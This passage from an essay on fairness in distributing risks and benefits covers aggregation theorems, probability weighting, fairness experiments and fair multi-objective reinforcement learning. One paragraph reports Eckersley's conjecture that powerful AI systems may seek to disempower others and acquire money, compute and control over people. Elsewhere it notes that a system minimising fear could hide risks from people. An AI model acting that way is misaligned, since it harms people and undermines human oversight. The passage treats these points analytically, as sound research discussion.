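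A planner can therefore reasonably respect people's values without accepting their probabilities, and evaluate every option using the best available estimates. This restores Harsanyi's conditions, but it gives a lot of power to whoever makes the estimates. If a company's engineers supply the crash probabilities, they could overrule objections from people who turn out to be right.

### Different attitudes to time

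People also differ in how much they care about the future. Reinforcement learning agents usually represent this with a discount factor, a number that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows what can go wrong when an agent combines objectives with different discount factors.

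In his example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The two objectives could also belong to two people who share a household robot.

| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3 | 3 |
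| Play once, then work | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table and makes the same choice, so it plays every day and ends up following the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. Suppose each objective and the combined one satisfy the expected utility axioms and lead to plans the agent will still want to follow later. Suppose also that the agent is indifferent between two options whenever they are equally good on every objective. If the objectives can have different discount factors, the combined reward has to depend on history, not just on the current state and action.

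The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Now playing again before starting work scores 2.68, while starting work at once scores 2.7, so the agent keeps to its plan. The agent needs to store only one extra number per objective, much as a planner has to remember past lotteries.

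But this favours patient people. After ten days, the weight on play is about 0.3% of the weight on work. If the weights belonged to two people, the system would by then give almost no weight to harm to the impatient one, even though that person would mind the harm just as much when it came. Pitis suggests gradually restoring the original weights, though this sacrifices some consistency. For serious harms, a designer could instead use the same discount factor for everyone, which removes the conflict.

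### Leaving the objective uncertain

These theorems don't make every objective arbitrary, since ex ante Pareto still ranks Lottery above Wider Spread without comparing one person's harm with another's. Each theorem shows only that certain assumptions can't all hold together, so a designer can ask which one to drop. The requirement that ties be transitive, for example, is a poor candidate, because the only rules that meet Arrow's other conditions without it give every member of some group a veto. For a system that allocates physical risks, it seems much better to drop the ban on comparing harms between people.

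Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, agrees that Arrow's constraints may not apply to AI. He is more worried about theorems in population ethics, which concerns choices that affect who will exist. In these theorems, several strong intuitions each imply that one possible population is better than another, and together the rankings form a circle. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking. Reward models trained on people's choices produce such a ranking, and they can violate voting axioms too. Eckersley therefore proposes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should have uncertain objectives.

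He considers two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, the system can leave a comparison between two options undecided, ranking neither higher and not treating them as equal. He proves that at least two comparisons in a cycle must then be undecided, because if only one were, the others would settle it by transitivity.

The second kind assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the n requirements in a circle, so the requirements' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities is 1/n or more. Concern for the worst-off, dominance and ex ante Pareto form such a circle in the dilemma between Lottery and a certain 0.6 for each person. A system that assigned all three principles the same probability of being wrong would have to set that probability to at least one in three.

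The system still has to act. Eckersley suggests it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but admits that none of these is ideal. A car about to crash has no time to ask, and doing nothing also puts someone at risk.

A system that may switch options whenever a comparison is open can also end up with a worse option than the one it started with. Suppose the comparisons between Lottery and Cheaper Single and between Cheaper Single and Wider Spread are both open. The system could switch from Lottery to Cheaper Single and then to Wider Spread, which is worse than Lottery for everyone. To avoid this, it would have to keep track of the options it had given up.

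Condorcet's circle can also arise when a system assigns probabilities to moral theories instead of counting votes. Suppose it gives a one-third chance to each of three rankings: X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y. It is then two-thirds sure that X is better than Y, that Y is better than Z and that Z is better than X, so following the more likely judgment for each pair would produce a circular ranking. Eckersley has a better rule: choose the option most likely to be best if it leads by a large enough margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Here the three options tie, so the system would ask.

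A separate argument for uncertainty applies when the people affected are unsure themselves. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, represent each person by a set of utility functions. A person ranks one option at least as high as another only if every function in the set assigns it at least as much utility. They assume that if nobody finds one option at least as good as another, the planner shouldn't either. It follows that however one function is chosen from each person's set, the planner's set must contain a weighted sum of the chosen functions. If the usual Pareto condition also holds and everyone is undecided in the same way, the planner must be undecided in that way too.

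Eckersley also conjectures that powerful AI systems that are certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others. He expects powerful systems with uncertain objectives not to do so unless others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture, and the second is open to doubt because money, computing power and control over other people would help with most objectives. A system unsure which objective was right could therefore still have a reason to acquire them.

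## How people judge who should bear a risk

A designer who has to drop one of these assumptions might ask what the people affected would choose. Psychologists and economists have studied how people judge risks and divide gains, and AI researchers have asked which principles people would give an AI assistant. The answers are hard to turn into a rule, because some reflect mistakes about probability and some contradict each other.

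### Small risks that seem large

People buy lottery tickets that cost more than they are worth on average, as if the tiny chance of winning were larger than it is. They also tend to treat large probabilities as smaller than they are. Behavioural economists describe both habits with a weighting function w, which turns a probability p into the weight w(p) that people seem to give it. A widely used version, by the economist Drazen Prelec, is

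w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α),

where α is between 0 and 1, and a lower α means more distortion. With α = 0.65, a 1% risk gets a weight of 0.067 and an 80% risk gets 0.69. Between the extremes of 0 and 1, the weight equals the probability only at about 0.37.

Heidari and colleagues apply this function to risk profiles, defining a policy's perceived harm as w(p1) + ... + w(pn), where w(pi) can stand for person i's own worry or for other people's discomfort about the risk to i. The table gives the results for the five policies and two additional, narrower lotteries at α = 0.65.

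| Policy | Summed expected harm | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 1 | 0.91 |
| Draw among A, B and C | 1 | 1.04 |
| Lottery | 1 | 1.16 |
| Shared Fate | 1 | 1.16 |
| Cheaper Single | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Wider Spread | 1.2 | 1.29 |

A 50% chance of harm feels like 45%, so splitting the risk of one certain harm equally between two people lowers the total perceived harm from 1 to about 0.9. A 25% chance feels like 29%, so splitting the risk among four people raises the total to about 1.2. Heidari and colleagues prove that, for every α below 1 and any number of people, the best way to distribute one unit of harm is a coin toss between two of them.

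The proof depends on the shape of the curve, which flattens as it rises until the risk reaches 0.37, then gets steeper. If two people each face a small risk, moving all of it to one of them lowers their total worry, because one person's relief at having no risk outweighs the other's extra worry. Above 0.37, equal risks feel better than unequal ones. Whatever the total harm, the best policy therefore gives at most one person a risk between 0 and 0.37, and everyone else either no risk or the same larger one.

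The coin toss gives the four people unequal chances. If they all have equally strong claims to escape the harm, leaving C and D out of the draw is unfair under Broome's theory of fairness. A planner could first draw two of the four at random and then toss a coin between them. Everyone would start with the same 25% risk, and two people could stop worrying after the first draw, but until then the perceived harm would still be 1.16.

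The model also doesn't capture every objection to singling someone out. It favours Cheaper Single even more than the plain sum does, because people underweight A's 80% risk.

A more serious problem is that the ranking depends on whether we describe the options as harms or benefits. For benefits, the goal is to maximize the perceived total. Heidari and colleagues find that an equal lottery does this when a benefit is scarce in a large population. When there is enough for a large share of people, they find it is better to guarantee the benefit to some and hold a lottery for the rest. But if one of four people will be harmed, we can also describe the outcome as three people escaping harm. If we score the chances of escape with the same α, Single gets 3, the coin toss 2.91 and Lottery 2.56. Single now ranks above the coin toss, although the policies have not changed.

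### The draft, the waste and the two switches

Heidari and colleagues' main example is the reform of the American military draft. Before the reform, men faced eight years of uncertainty about being drafted. The new system called up 20-year-olds first, lowered a man's priority each year after that, and used a lottery of birthdays to set the order within each age group.

Suppose the army needs 40 men and there are 100 in each of eight age groups. If all 800 share the risk equally, each has a 5% chance of being taken, and the perceived harm is 104. If the army takes all 40 from one age group, each of the 100 men in that group has a 40% chance, and the perceived harm is 39.

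The reform fits the model, but it also shortened the wait, which benefits even men who judge probabilities perfectly. And every man who reached 20 under the new system spent a year at the top of the list, so the reform concentrated the risk in one year of a man's life more than on particular men.

Another example, adapted from Robert Sapolsky, fits the model less well. A company can dispose of toxic waste in three ways, each of which causes three expected deaths. It can bury the waste next to a remote house, where it kills the three residents, spread it over a region where a community lives, or vent it over a city of three million. Heidari and colleagues suggest that people may find the middle option least disturbing. With α = 0.65, the perceived harm is 3 for the house, about 90 for a community of 3,000 and about 12,000 for the city. With this function, the middle option has the lowest perceived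 harm only if the community has eight people or fewer. That limit is the same for every α below 1, because any risk below about 0.37 feels larger than it is. Perhaps people don't judge a policy by adding up everyone's distorted risk.

The closest match is a machine that some American states used for executions. Two people threw switches at the same time, and a computer randomly chose which of two sets of syringes to inject. It then erased the record, so neither person learned who had killed the prisoner. The harm here is the feeling of guilt, so it makes sense to measure it by how the probability feels.

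It makes less sense for physical harms. Heidari and colleagues don't recommend any way of allocating risk, and they report that experts disagree about whether policy should respond to mistaken perceptions. Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks governments should generally try to inform people who neglect how small a probability is. If information doesn't help, he thinks governments should respond when the benefits exceed the costs, because even excessive fear is a significant problem.

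This suggests counting fear as a separate harm and leaving the probabilities unchanged. If 100 people enter a lottery for one injury, the perceived harm is 6.7 injuries, but only one person gets hurt. If the others lose sleep over it, a designer can add the lost sleep to the one injury. An AI system that minimised perceived harm would instead treat their worry as almost six more injuries. A drawback of counting fear is that a system could reduce it by hiding the risk.

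### Victims already chosen

Heidari and colleagues link the discomfort about Single to the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to care more about a known victim than an unknown one. Recent replications have weakened the evidence for this effect. In 2024, Maier and colleagues repeated Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic's well-known 2007 study of charitable donations. They found that identifying the victim explained practically none of the variation in donations, at most about 0.3%, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated another classic experiment with 2,003 Americans. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, they found no evidence that people would give more to a single identified victim than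 to a single unidentified one.

These replications tested appeals for donations. *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) describes an experiment that is closer to the comparison between Single and Lottery. Participants could compensate people who lost money, and they were more willing to do so if the experimenters had already determined the losers than if the experimenters were about to determine them. Participants learned nothing personal about the losers in either case.

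If that result is reliable, people may sympathise more with A under Single only because the choice comes earlier. But Lottery also produces a known victim as soon as the draw ends. A planner who preferred Lottery for this reason alone would be sparing her own feelings for a while, which is a much weaker reason than owing A a chance.

### When equal chances aren't enough

*Just Luck* (Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people accept whatever inequality a fair gamble produces, as they would if equal chances were all that mattered. The participants were 119 students at a Norwegian business school. Of these, 78 each made four choices between a gamble with an even chance of 800 kroner or nothing and a safe sum of 400, 300, 200 or 25 kroner. The experimenters then paired people who had faced the same choice, pooled their earnings and asked each of them how to divide the money.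 The other 41 students were spectators, who divided other people's earnings for a fixed fee of 350 kroner.

Spectators split the money equally more than 40% of the time when a winning gambler was paired with a losing one, but only about 20% of the time when a gambler was paired with someone who had chosen the safe option. Losing gamblers got about 30% of the 800 kroner on average. This share didn't depend on the value of the safe option, even when that value was so low that everyone gambled.

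Cappelen and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the students cared only about equal chances and about 30% wanted to equalise all earnings. The rest wanted to equalise differences in earnings that came from luck, but not those that came from people's choices. The students who divided their own earnings had similar views about fairness to the spectators, but took more for themselves.

The most popular single view was that only people's prospects matter, but most of the students wanted more than equal chances. The experiment doesn't show that they would reject Lottery, because money can be redistributed after a gamble, but an injury such as a broken leg can't. The findings support compensating whoever loses a draw, but they don't help much in choosing between policies that cause harms no payment can repair. The students had also chosen whether to gamble, while A, B, C and D have no choice.

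### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose a principle before they knew how it would affect them. Across five online studies, they recruited 2,508 people and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were bots, although in most of the studies participants thought they were human. Group members were assigned fields at random, and some fields had far more trees than others.

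Participants chose between two principles for the assistant. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping people who already had good fields, or it could collect trees for the most disadvantaged. Weidinger and colleagues call the second principle prioritarian, but they describe it as making the lowest harvest as large as possible, which is maximin. In half of the conditions, participants chose behind a veil of ignorance and learned which field they had only afterward. The control group knew from the start.

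| Study | Participants recruited | What was different | Effect of the veil on the odds of helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times as high |
| 5 | 235 | "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No significant effect |

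The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, so the effect is probably closer to a doubling of the odds than to the first study's ninefold increase. People behind the veil had an equal chance of getting each field, as Harsanyi's impartial observer does. He predicted that people in this position would maximise the average, but most chose to help the worst-off. The largest bonus for harvesting was £1.50, so it is hard to believe they were protecting themselves from a disastrous loss.

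Weidinger and colleagues conclude that fairness matters more than caution. In the first study, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk. But participants gave their explanations after the harvest, and someone who has helped the worst-off will naturally call the choice fair. In the fourth study, participants who cited fairness were more likely to choose the principle of helping the worst-off, even though they knew that the other players were bots. Participants may therefore have partly used "fair" as a convenient word for choices they had made for other reasons.

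Participants then got a new field and said which principle they would want in another, hypothetical round. The interesting cases are people whose original principle had helped them but would now exclude them. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept to that principle, compared with 30% in the control group. Many in the control group had probably chosen it because they had a poor field, so their switching isn't surprising. Among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest, only 29% of those who chose behind the veil and 33% of the control group kept to that principle.

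The veil's effect may depend on the wording. In the fifth study, participants saw only charts of the results, with no description of the principles, and the veil had no clear effect. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need words to reason about morality, but the word "disadvantaged" may itself have encouraged people to help. With 235 participants, the study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

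These results support some priority for the worst-off when an assistant distributes benefits. They can't show how much, because participants had only two options and couldn't choose, for example, a guaranteed minimum plus the highest total above it. The choice also involved no risk of harm, so the results don't distinguish Single from Lottery.

### One death and five million headaches

Some judgments about harm are hard to combine even when people are confident of each one. Norcross, in *Comparing Harms*, imagines that a vast number of people have minor headaches that will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. Many people think that no number of headaches could be as bad as a death. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that most of us are committed to denying this, because we also accept the second and third of these claims:

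1. One premature death is worse than any number of moderate headaches lasting a day.
2. Five million people each facing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worse than one death.
3. Five million moderate headaches lasting a day are worse than five million one-in-a-million risks of death.

The last two claims imply that five million headaches are worse than one death, if "worse than" is transitive. The second claim looks secure, because the risks cause five deaths on average and the chance that nobody dies is below 1%. The third reflects how people behave, since someone with a headache will happily drive to a pharmacy despite a small risk of a fatal crash. Norcross rejects the first claim and concludes that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

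Beckers and colleagues think that the circle disappears once we look at Norcross's examples, because people are judging two different things in them. In the example for the third claim, five million people each drive out to buy headache pills. In the example for the second, five million people in a city run a small risk of dying from a poisonous gas. People have driven many times without a fatal accident, so they treat that risk as zero. They have only read about the gas, so they overweight its risk. With Prelec's function and α = 0.65, the gas would seem as bad as about 20,000 deaths.

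Experience could well explain why the two cases feel different. Beckers and colleagues point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result. But a planner still has to decide how much weight to give five million small risks. If she uses the true probabilities, both cases involve five expected deaths and the conflict returns. The cases also differ in consent, which has nothing to do with misjudging risk. Drivers choose the risk to cure their own headaches, while the gas threatens people who haven't agreed to it.

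### Claims too weak to count

Other philosophers keep the first claim by limiting which harms can add up. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgments. Many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm.

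His principle, "Aggregate Relevant Claims", covers both. As *On Limited Aggregation* explains, everyone with something at stake has a claim to help, and a claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. One should then satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims. Mann (2026), who defends a view of this kind, says a claim to avoid a mild headache is too weak to be relevant to a claim to avoid premature death.

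Philosophers who think one person's lost finger shouldn't count against another person's life disagree about why. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) lists several answers, including that considering the finger would disrespect the dying person. Voorhoeve's answer is that nobody may prefer saving her own finger to saving another person's life.

To apply the principle to Norcross's risks, we have to decide whether to measure claims before or after the risk is resolved. If we measure them before, each of the five million people has only a millionth of a claim against death. That is too weak to count against the claim of someone who will certainly die, so we should save the one person and accept five expected deaths. If we measure them after, about five people have full claims against death, and we should save them instead. But the headaches are then irrelevant next to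 the deaths, so a planner would have to stop everyone from driving to the pharmacy, even though each of them would rather take the risk.

| Rule | One death is worse than any number of headaches | The small risks are worse than one death | The headaches are worse than the small risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding all harms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relevant claims, before the risk is resolved | Yes | No | Yes |
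| Relevant claims, after the risk is resolved | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rule is inconsistent with one of the claims. The rule in the middle row leads to four extra deaths on average, which seems too many to accept just to preserve the intuition about headaches.

Limited aggregation can also produce circular rankings. Suppose a claim is relevant only if it is at least a third as strong as the strongest claim against it. One death is then outweighed by a harm half as bad to each of four people, which is outweighed by a harm half as bad again to each of sixteen people, and so on, because each step doubles the total harm. After twenty steps, about a trillion people each have a claim a millionth as strong as the first. Those claims are too weak to be relevant against the single death, so the death outweighs them all.

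Joe Horton has raised another difficulty, which Hart calls a supposed "fatal dilemma". On some versions of the view, a losing group can become the winner even though the other group has gained more and stronger claims. For example, suppose a claim is relevant only if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing claim. A group of 100 people with claims of strength 10 then beats a group of 20 people with claims of strength 40, by 1,000 to 800. Now add two claims of 101 to the first group and one claim of 100 to the second. The claims of 10 are too weak to be relevant against the claim of 100, so the second group wins by 900 to 202.

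Versions that avoid this result have a different problem. Two groups that each lose to a different group can win when they combine against the two that beat them. Hart argues that the dilemma isn't fatal, but a system using such a rule could change its decision about 120 people because three more arrived, even though two of the three joined the side that then lost.

### A penalty for singling out a group

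Beckers and colleagues sum harm across people but add a penalty when it is concentrated in one group. Suppose two policies each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000, but one harms people at random and the other harms only members of one identifiable population, such as poor African Americans. Beckers and colleagues expect us to feel very differently about the two. Their model therefore lists groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately. It adds up everyone's expected harm, which a designer may calculate with weighted probabilities, and adds a fixed penalty if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population average by more than a threshold.

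A group can be a single person. If we list each of the four people, leave the probabilities unweighted, and set both the threshold and the penalty at 0.5, the five policies get these scores:

| Policy | Summed expected harm | Largest gap above the average | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Lottery | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared Fate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheaper Single | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
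| Wider Spread | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The penalty puts Lottery ahead of Single and Cheaper Single, as many people would want. But someone has to list the groups in advance. Beckers and colleagues mention a new freeway that harms the residents of one racially integrated, middle-class neighbourhood. A list based on gender and ethnicity would not include these residents as a group.

They suggest that the list could include every group of up to five people. The average harm in a group can't exceed the harm to its worst-off member, so this amounts to listing every individual. In a large population, any policy that seriously harms somebody for certain then gets the penalty, and the rule goes back to comparing sums. Suppose Billy's hospital serves 1,000 people and the default for everyone is survival. Killing Billy for his organs harms him far more than the average, but refusing to operate does the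 same to the five patients. Both options get one penalty and the sum favours killing Billy, so only a different default would protect him.

A fixed penalty can't explain why one death seems worse than any number of headaches, although Beckers and colleagues also suggest that the penalty could. If the penalty equals ten deaths and a headache is a millionth as bad as a death, one death scores 11 and twelve million headaches score 12, so the headaches count as worse.

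Another problem is that the score jumps at the threshold. If only A is at risk, a 66% risk scores 0.66 and a 67% risk scores 1.17. Above the threshold, the penalty stays the same even if harm is certain. A system that minimised the score would have a strong incentive to keep A's risk just below the threshold, but no extra incentive to reduce it further.

An AI system following this rule could even have a reason to harm other people. Suppose A's risk is 68% and nobody else faces any, which scores 1.18. Giving B, C and D a 2% risk each raises the average just enough to remove the penalty, and the score falls to 0.74. The rule therefore ranks a policy higher even though it is worse for three people and better for nobody. Parfit's levelling-down objection applies in full because the rule ranks the change as better overall, not just in one respect.

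A penalty proportional to the gap would remove the jump. If the penalty is c times the gap between the worst-off person's risk and the average, extra risk to one of the others raises the score whenever c is less than 4, the number of people. The designer still has to choose c. Cheaper Single ranks above Lottery if c is less than one third, and Lottery ranks above Cheaper Single if c is greater.

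## Training an agent on a fairness-sensitive objective

After choosing a rule and its constants, a designer still has to turn the rule into something a machine can learn to maximise. In reinforcement learning, a state describes the agent's situation, an action is something the agent can do in that state, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the agent receives a reward and moves to a new state, which often depends partly on chance. One run from start to finish is called an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. A standard agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

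Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a logistics company whose agent maximises completed deliveries. Deliveries go up, but service to some places gets much worse, perhaps because the agent concentrates on tightly packed neighbourhoods. When the engineers raise the reward for serving the neglected places, service to other places gets worse. Fan and colleagues instead use a reward vector with one entry per customer. Any social welfare function can turn this vector into the single number that the agent maximises, a step called scalarisation.

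### Weighted sums and their limits

A weighted sum is the easiest scalarisation to train on, because the agent can turn each reward vector into a number as it arrives and use standard algorithms unchanged. These algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the reward for the best action there plus the expected value of the next state. Past rewards don't affect the choice of action, because they add the same amount to every option's total.

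But an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of returns will never choose some fair outcomes. Suppose it can produce returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4) for two customers. If the weights are a and 1 − a, the better of the two lopsided options always scores at least 5, while (4, 4) scores 4. No choice of weights makes the agent serve both customers, so raising the weight on the neglected one can only change which of them gets nothing.

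### When past rewards matter

The geometric mean and the generalised Gini function can both select (4, 4), but the Bellman equation does not hold for them. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example with a Gini weight of 0.8 on the worse-off user and 0.2 on the better-off one. The agent has already given the first user 10 and the second nothing, and it can now either give the second user 10 or give each of them 5.

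| Last action | Score of the new rewards alone | Score of the final totals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to the second user | 2 | 10 |
| 5 to each | 5 | 7 |

An agent that looks only at future rewards gives each user 5, although giving the second user 10 would make them equal.

The usual fix is to add everyone's running total to the state and reward the agent for each increase in welfare. Welfare is 2 before the last action, so giving the second user 10 earns a reward of 8, while giving each user 5 earns 5. Over an episode, these increases add up to the final welfare (less its starting value), so the Bellman equation holds again. However, adding the totals makes the problem much larger. If each of four people can have received any whole number of units from 0 to 10, every original state becomes 14,641 states.

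### Two orders of operation

When chance plays a part, the designer must also decide whether to average before or after applying the welfare function. Write G for the vector of returns and W for the welfare function. The ex ante order maximises W(E[G]), the welfare of expected returns, and the ex post order maximises E[W(G)], the expected welfare of returns. If each person starts with 1 and loses it when harmed, the rules become these objectives:

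| Rule | Ex ante objective | Ex post objective |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Σ E[Gi] | The same |
| Maximin | min E[Gi] | E[min Gi] |
| Prioritarian, with concave g | Σ g(E[Gi]) | E[Σ g(Gi)] |
| Generalised Gini | Gini score of the expected returns | Expected Gini score of the returns |
| Epstein and Segal's quadratic rule | W(E[G]) | None, since the rule concerns chances |

With a power mean as W, the ex post order is Fleurbaey's criterion.

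The smallest example has one step, one good worth 1 and two users. Suppose the agent could also replace the good with something worth 0.4 to each of them. Under maximin the scores are:

| Policy | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the good to the first user | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for it | 0.5 | 0 |
| Give each user 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The coin toss gives each user an expected 0.5, but somebody always gets nothing. Fan and colleagues use a similar example to argue for the ex post order, because they don't want to call a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode. For a concave welfare function, the ex post score never exceeds the ex ante score.

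The order also determines whether the agent needs to randomize or to remember past rewards. Ex post, choosing between two options at random scores the average of their results, so it never beats the better option. Memory, however, can matter a lot. In another of Fan and colleagues' examples, chance first gives one of n users a reward of 1. The agent can then give 1 to everyone except one user of its choice. If it remembers who was lucky, it can leave that user out, so everyone ends up with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. If it doesn't remember, it leaves out the right user only one time in n. The rest of the time someone ends up with 0, which makes the geometric mean 0. With four users, forgetting lowers the expected score from 1 to 0.25.

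Ex ante, a forgetful agent that picks at random does perfectly well in this example, because every user expects 1/n from the first step and 1 − 1/n from the second. The same is true in general. Expected returns depend only on how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state, and a memoryless policy that randomises in the right proportions can match those frequencies. (This is a policy fixed before the first step. A planner who keeps reconsidering, like the one who re-tossed the coin for the kidney, still needs a record.)

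In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) connect the choice to how people experience the results. A commuter may reasonably pick the route that is fastest on average, since bad days even out. A patient choosing a treatment cares about her own result, not the average over all patients. By that test, the ex ante order suits small benefits that the same people receive repeatedly and is a poor fit for deaths.

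### An ex post algorithm

Fan and colleagues' Welfare Q-Learning adapts Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating how good each action is in each state. In their version, each entry is a vector of expected future rewards, one per user. The agent also tracks the rewards each user has received so far. At each step, it adds these to the expected future rewards for each available action and chooses the action whose total vector has the highest welfare, except when it occasionally explores at random.

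They tested it with the geometric mean in two small grid worlds. In one, a taxi serves several routes and each route counts as a user. In the other, an agent gathers gold, gems and swords. They compared the method with three baselines:

- the best weighted sum they could find by searching over weights
- the same learned table, used without memory of past rewards
- a rotation between policies that each serve a single user

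Over 50 runs, Welfare Q-Learning had the highest average geometric mean in both worlds. Rotation came close in the taxi world when it switched every 227 steps, an interval found by search. It did worse in the gathering world because the agent walked past resources it wasn't currently collecting. The agent maximizing the weighted sum largely ignored swords. When Fan and colleagues rescaled the value of swords to 50, that agent gathered swords and ignored gems, while the agent maximizing the geometric mean kept roughly the same balance.

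The method doesn't guarantee the best policy for its own objective, because it averages over possible futures before applying the welfare function. Suppose one action gives two users either (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another gives each user 0.4. The table records the first action as (0.5, 0.5), so the agent chooses it, although its expected geometric mean is 0 and the other action's is 0.4.

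Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Fan and colleagues prove that even approximating the best expected geometric mean beyond a certain accuracy is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm exists. Their proof turns a known hard problem, dividing indivisible items among people, into a task where the agent hands out one item per step. The ex ante version is easier. An agent can reach any weighted average of its policies' expected returns by randomising between them, so the achievable expected returns form a convex set, and efficient methods exist for maximising a concave function over such a set.

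### Steering a trained agent

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, want to make an agent fairer after training, without changing its policy network. They argue for the ex ante order, on the ground that maximising expected welfare can't guarantee fair treatment. Their method trains a second, small network, a critic, to estimate how much each action would add to welfare given the running totals. It then adjusts the original policy π by the formula

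new probability of action a ∝ π(a) × exp(Q(a)/β),

where Q(a) is the critic's estimate and a smaller β gives fairness more influence. If the original policy takes one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the second becomes equally likely once the critic rates it higher by 2.2β.

The theory doesn't match the argument for it. The critic learns from increases in welfare within each episode, which add up to the welfare of that episode's returns, so the method maximises the ex post objective. Suppose a good worth 1 can go to only one of two users, and the Gini weights are 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the better-off. Tossing a coin for the good scores 0.5 ex ante, but the critic would value it at 0.2, the same as always giving the good to one user. Siddique and colleagues nevertheless evaluate the trained agents ex ante, by averaging returns over 100 episodes before applying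 the Gini function. A policy's ex ante and ex post scores are equal if the users finish in the same order, from worst-off to best-off, in every episode, and they differ if chance changes that order.

The experiments had mixed results. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, steered agents kept the rarer species at higher numbers than ordinary agents or agents trained on the Gini function from the start. In a second task, the agent harvested four crops that regrow at different rates. The table shows average results over five training runs with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

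| Agent | Total reward | Least-harvested crop | Most-harvested crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sum | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| The same agent, steered | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Trained on the Gini function | 483 | 52 | 203 |

The steered agents raised the total, and the two crops in the middle went from almost nothing to about 80 combined. Siddique and colleagues call these agents both fair and efficient, but if each crop were a person, the worst-off would still have practically nothing. This may be because, under the formula, an action that the original policy takes once in 10,000 steps needs a critic score more than 9β higher than the usual action's to become as likely, and the critic was trained on few examples of where the rare action leads.

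Training on the Gini function from the start helped the worst-off crop a great deal but reduced the total reward by 31%. With two other learning algorithms, the same objective left the worst-off crop at 0.00 and 0.05. A designer therefore has to check what each person receives, since the objective alone doesn't ensure that training finds a fair policy.

### Learning an ex ante objective

Ordinary Q-learning has trouble with the ex ante order because it chooses each action using only what the agent knows in its current state. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with a spacecraft that must deliver a shipment and return as quickly as possible, with at least an 88% chance of success. On each leg, a direct route is faster but succeeds only 90% of the time, while an indirect route always succeeds. The best plan is to go out directly and return indirectly, which takes 14.5 units of time on average.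 But once the agent has arrived, the direct route home has a 90% chance of success, which appears to meet the 88% target. An agent that always returns directly can meet the target for the whole trip only by going out indirectly, which takes 19.9 units.

To choose correctly on the way home, the agent has to count the trips on which it never arrived. A fairness objective similarly requires the agent to count branches that didn't happen, because what a person would have received in them affects whether her expected return is low.

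Tu and colleagues prove that when people are interchangeable, the agent can avoid this difficulty by maximising the plain sum, provided its policy treats everyone alike and breaks ties at random. Randomly shuffling people's names before a policy starts keeps the expected total the same and gives each person the average expected outcome. No symmetric concave welfare function ranks the original policy's unequal expectations above these equal ones, so a policy with the highest total, once shuffled, is also the fairest ex ante. If the option that harms A with a lower total harm were also available for B, C and D, the agent would choose one of the four at random to bear it, leaving each with a risk of 0.2.

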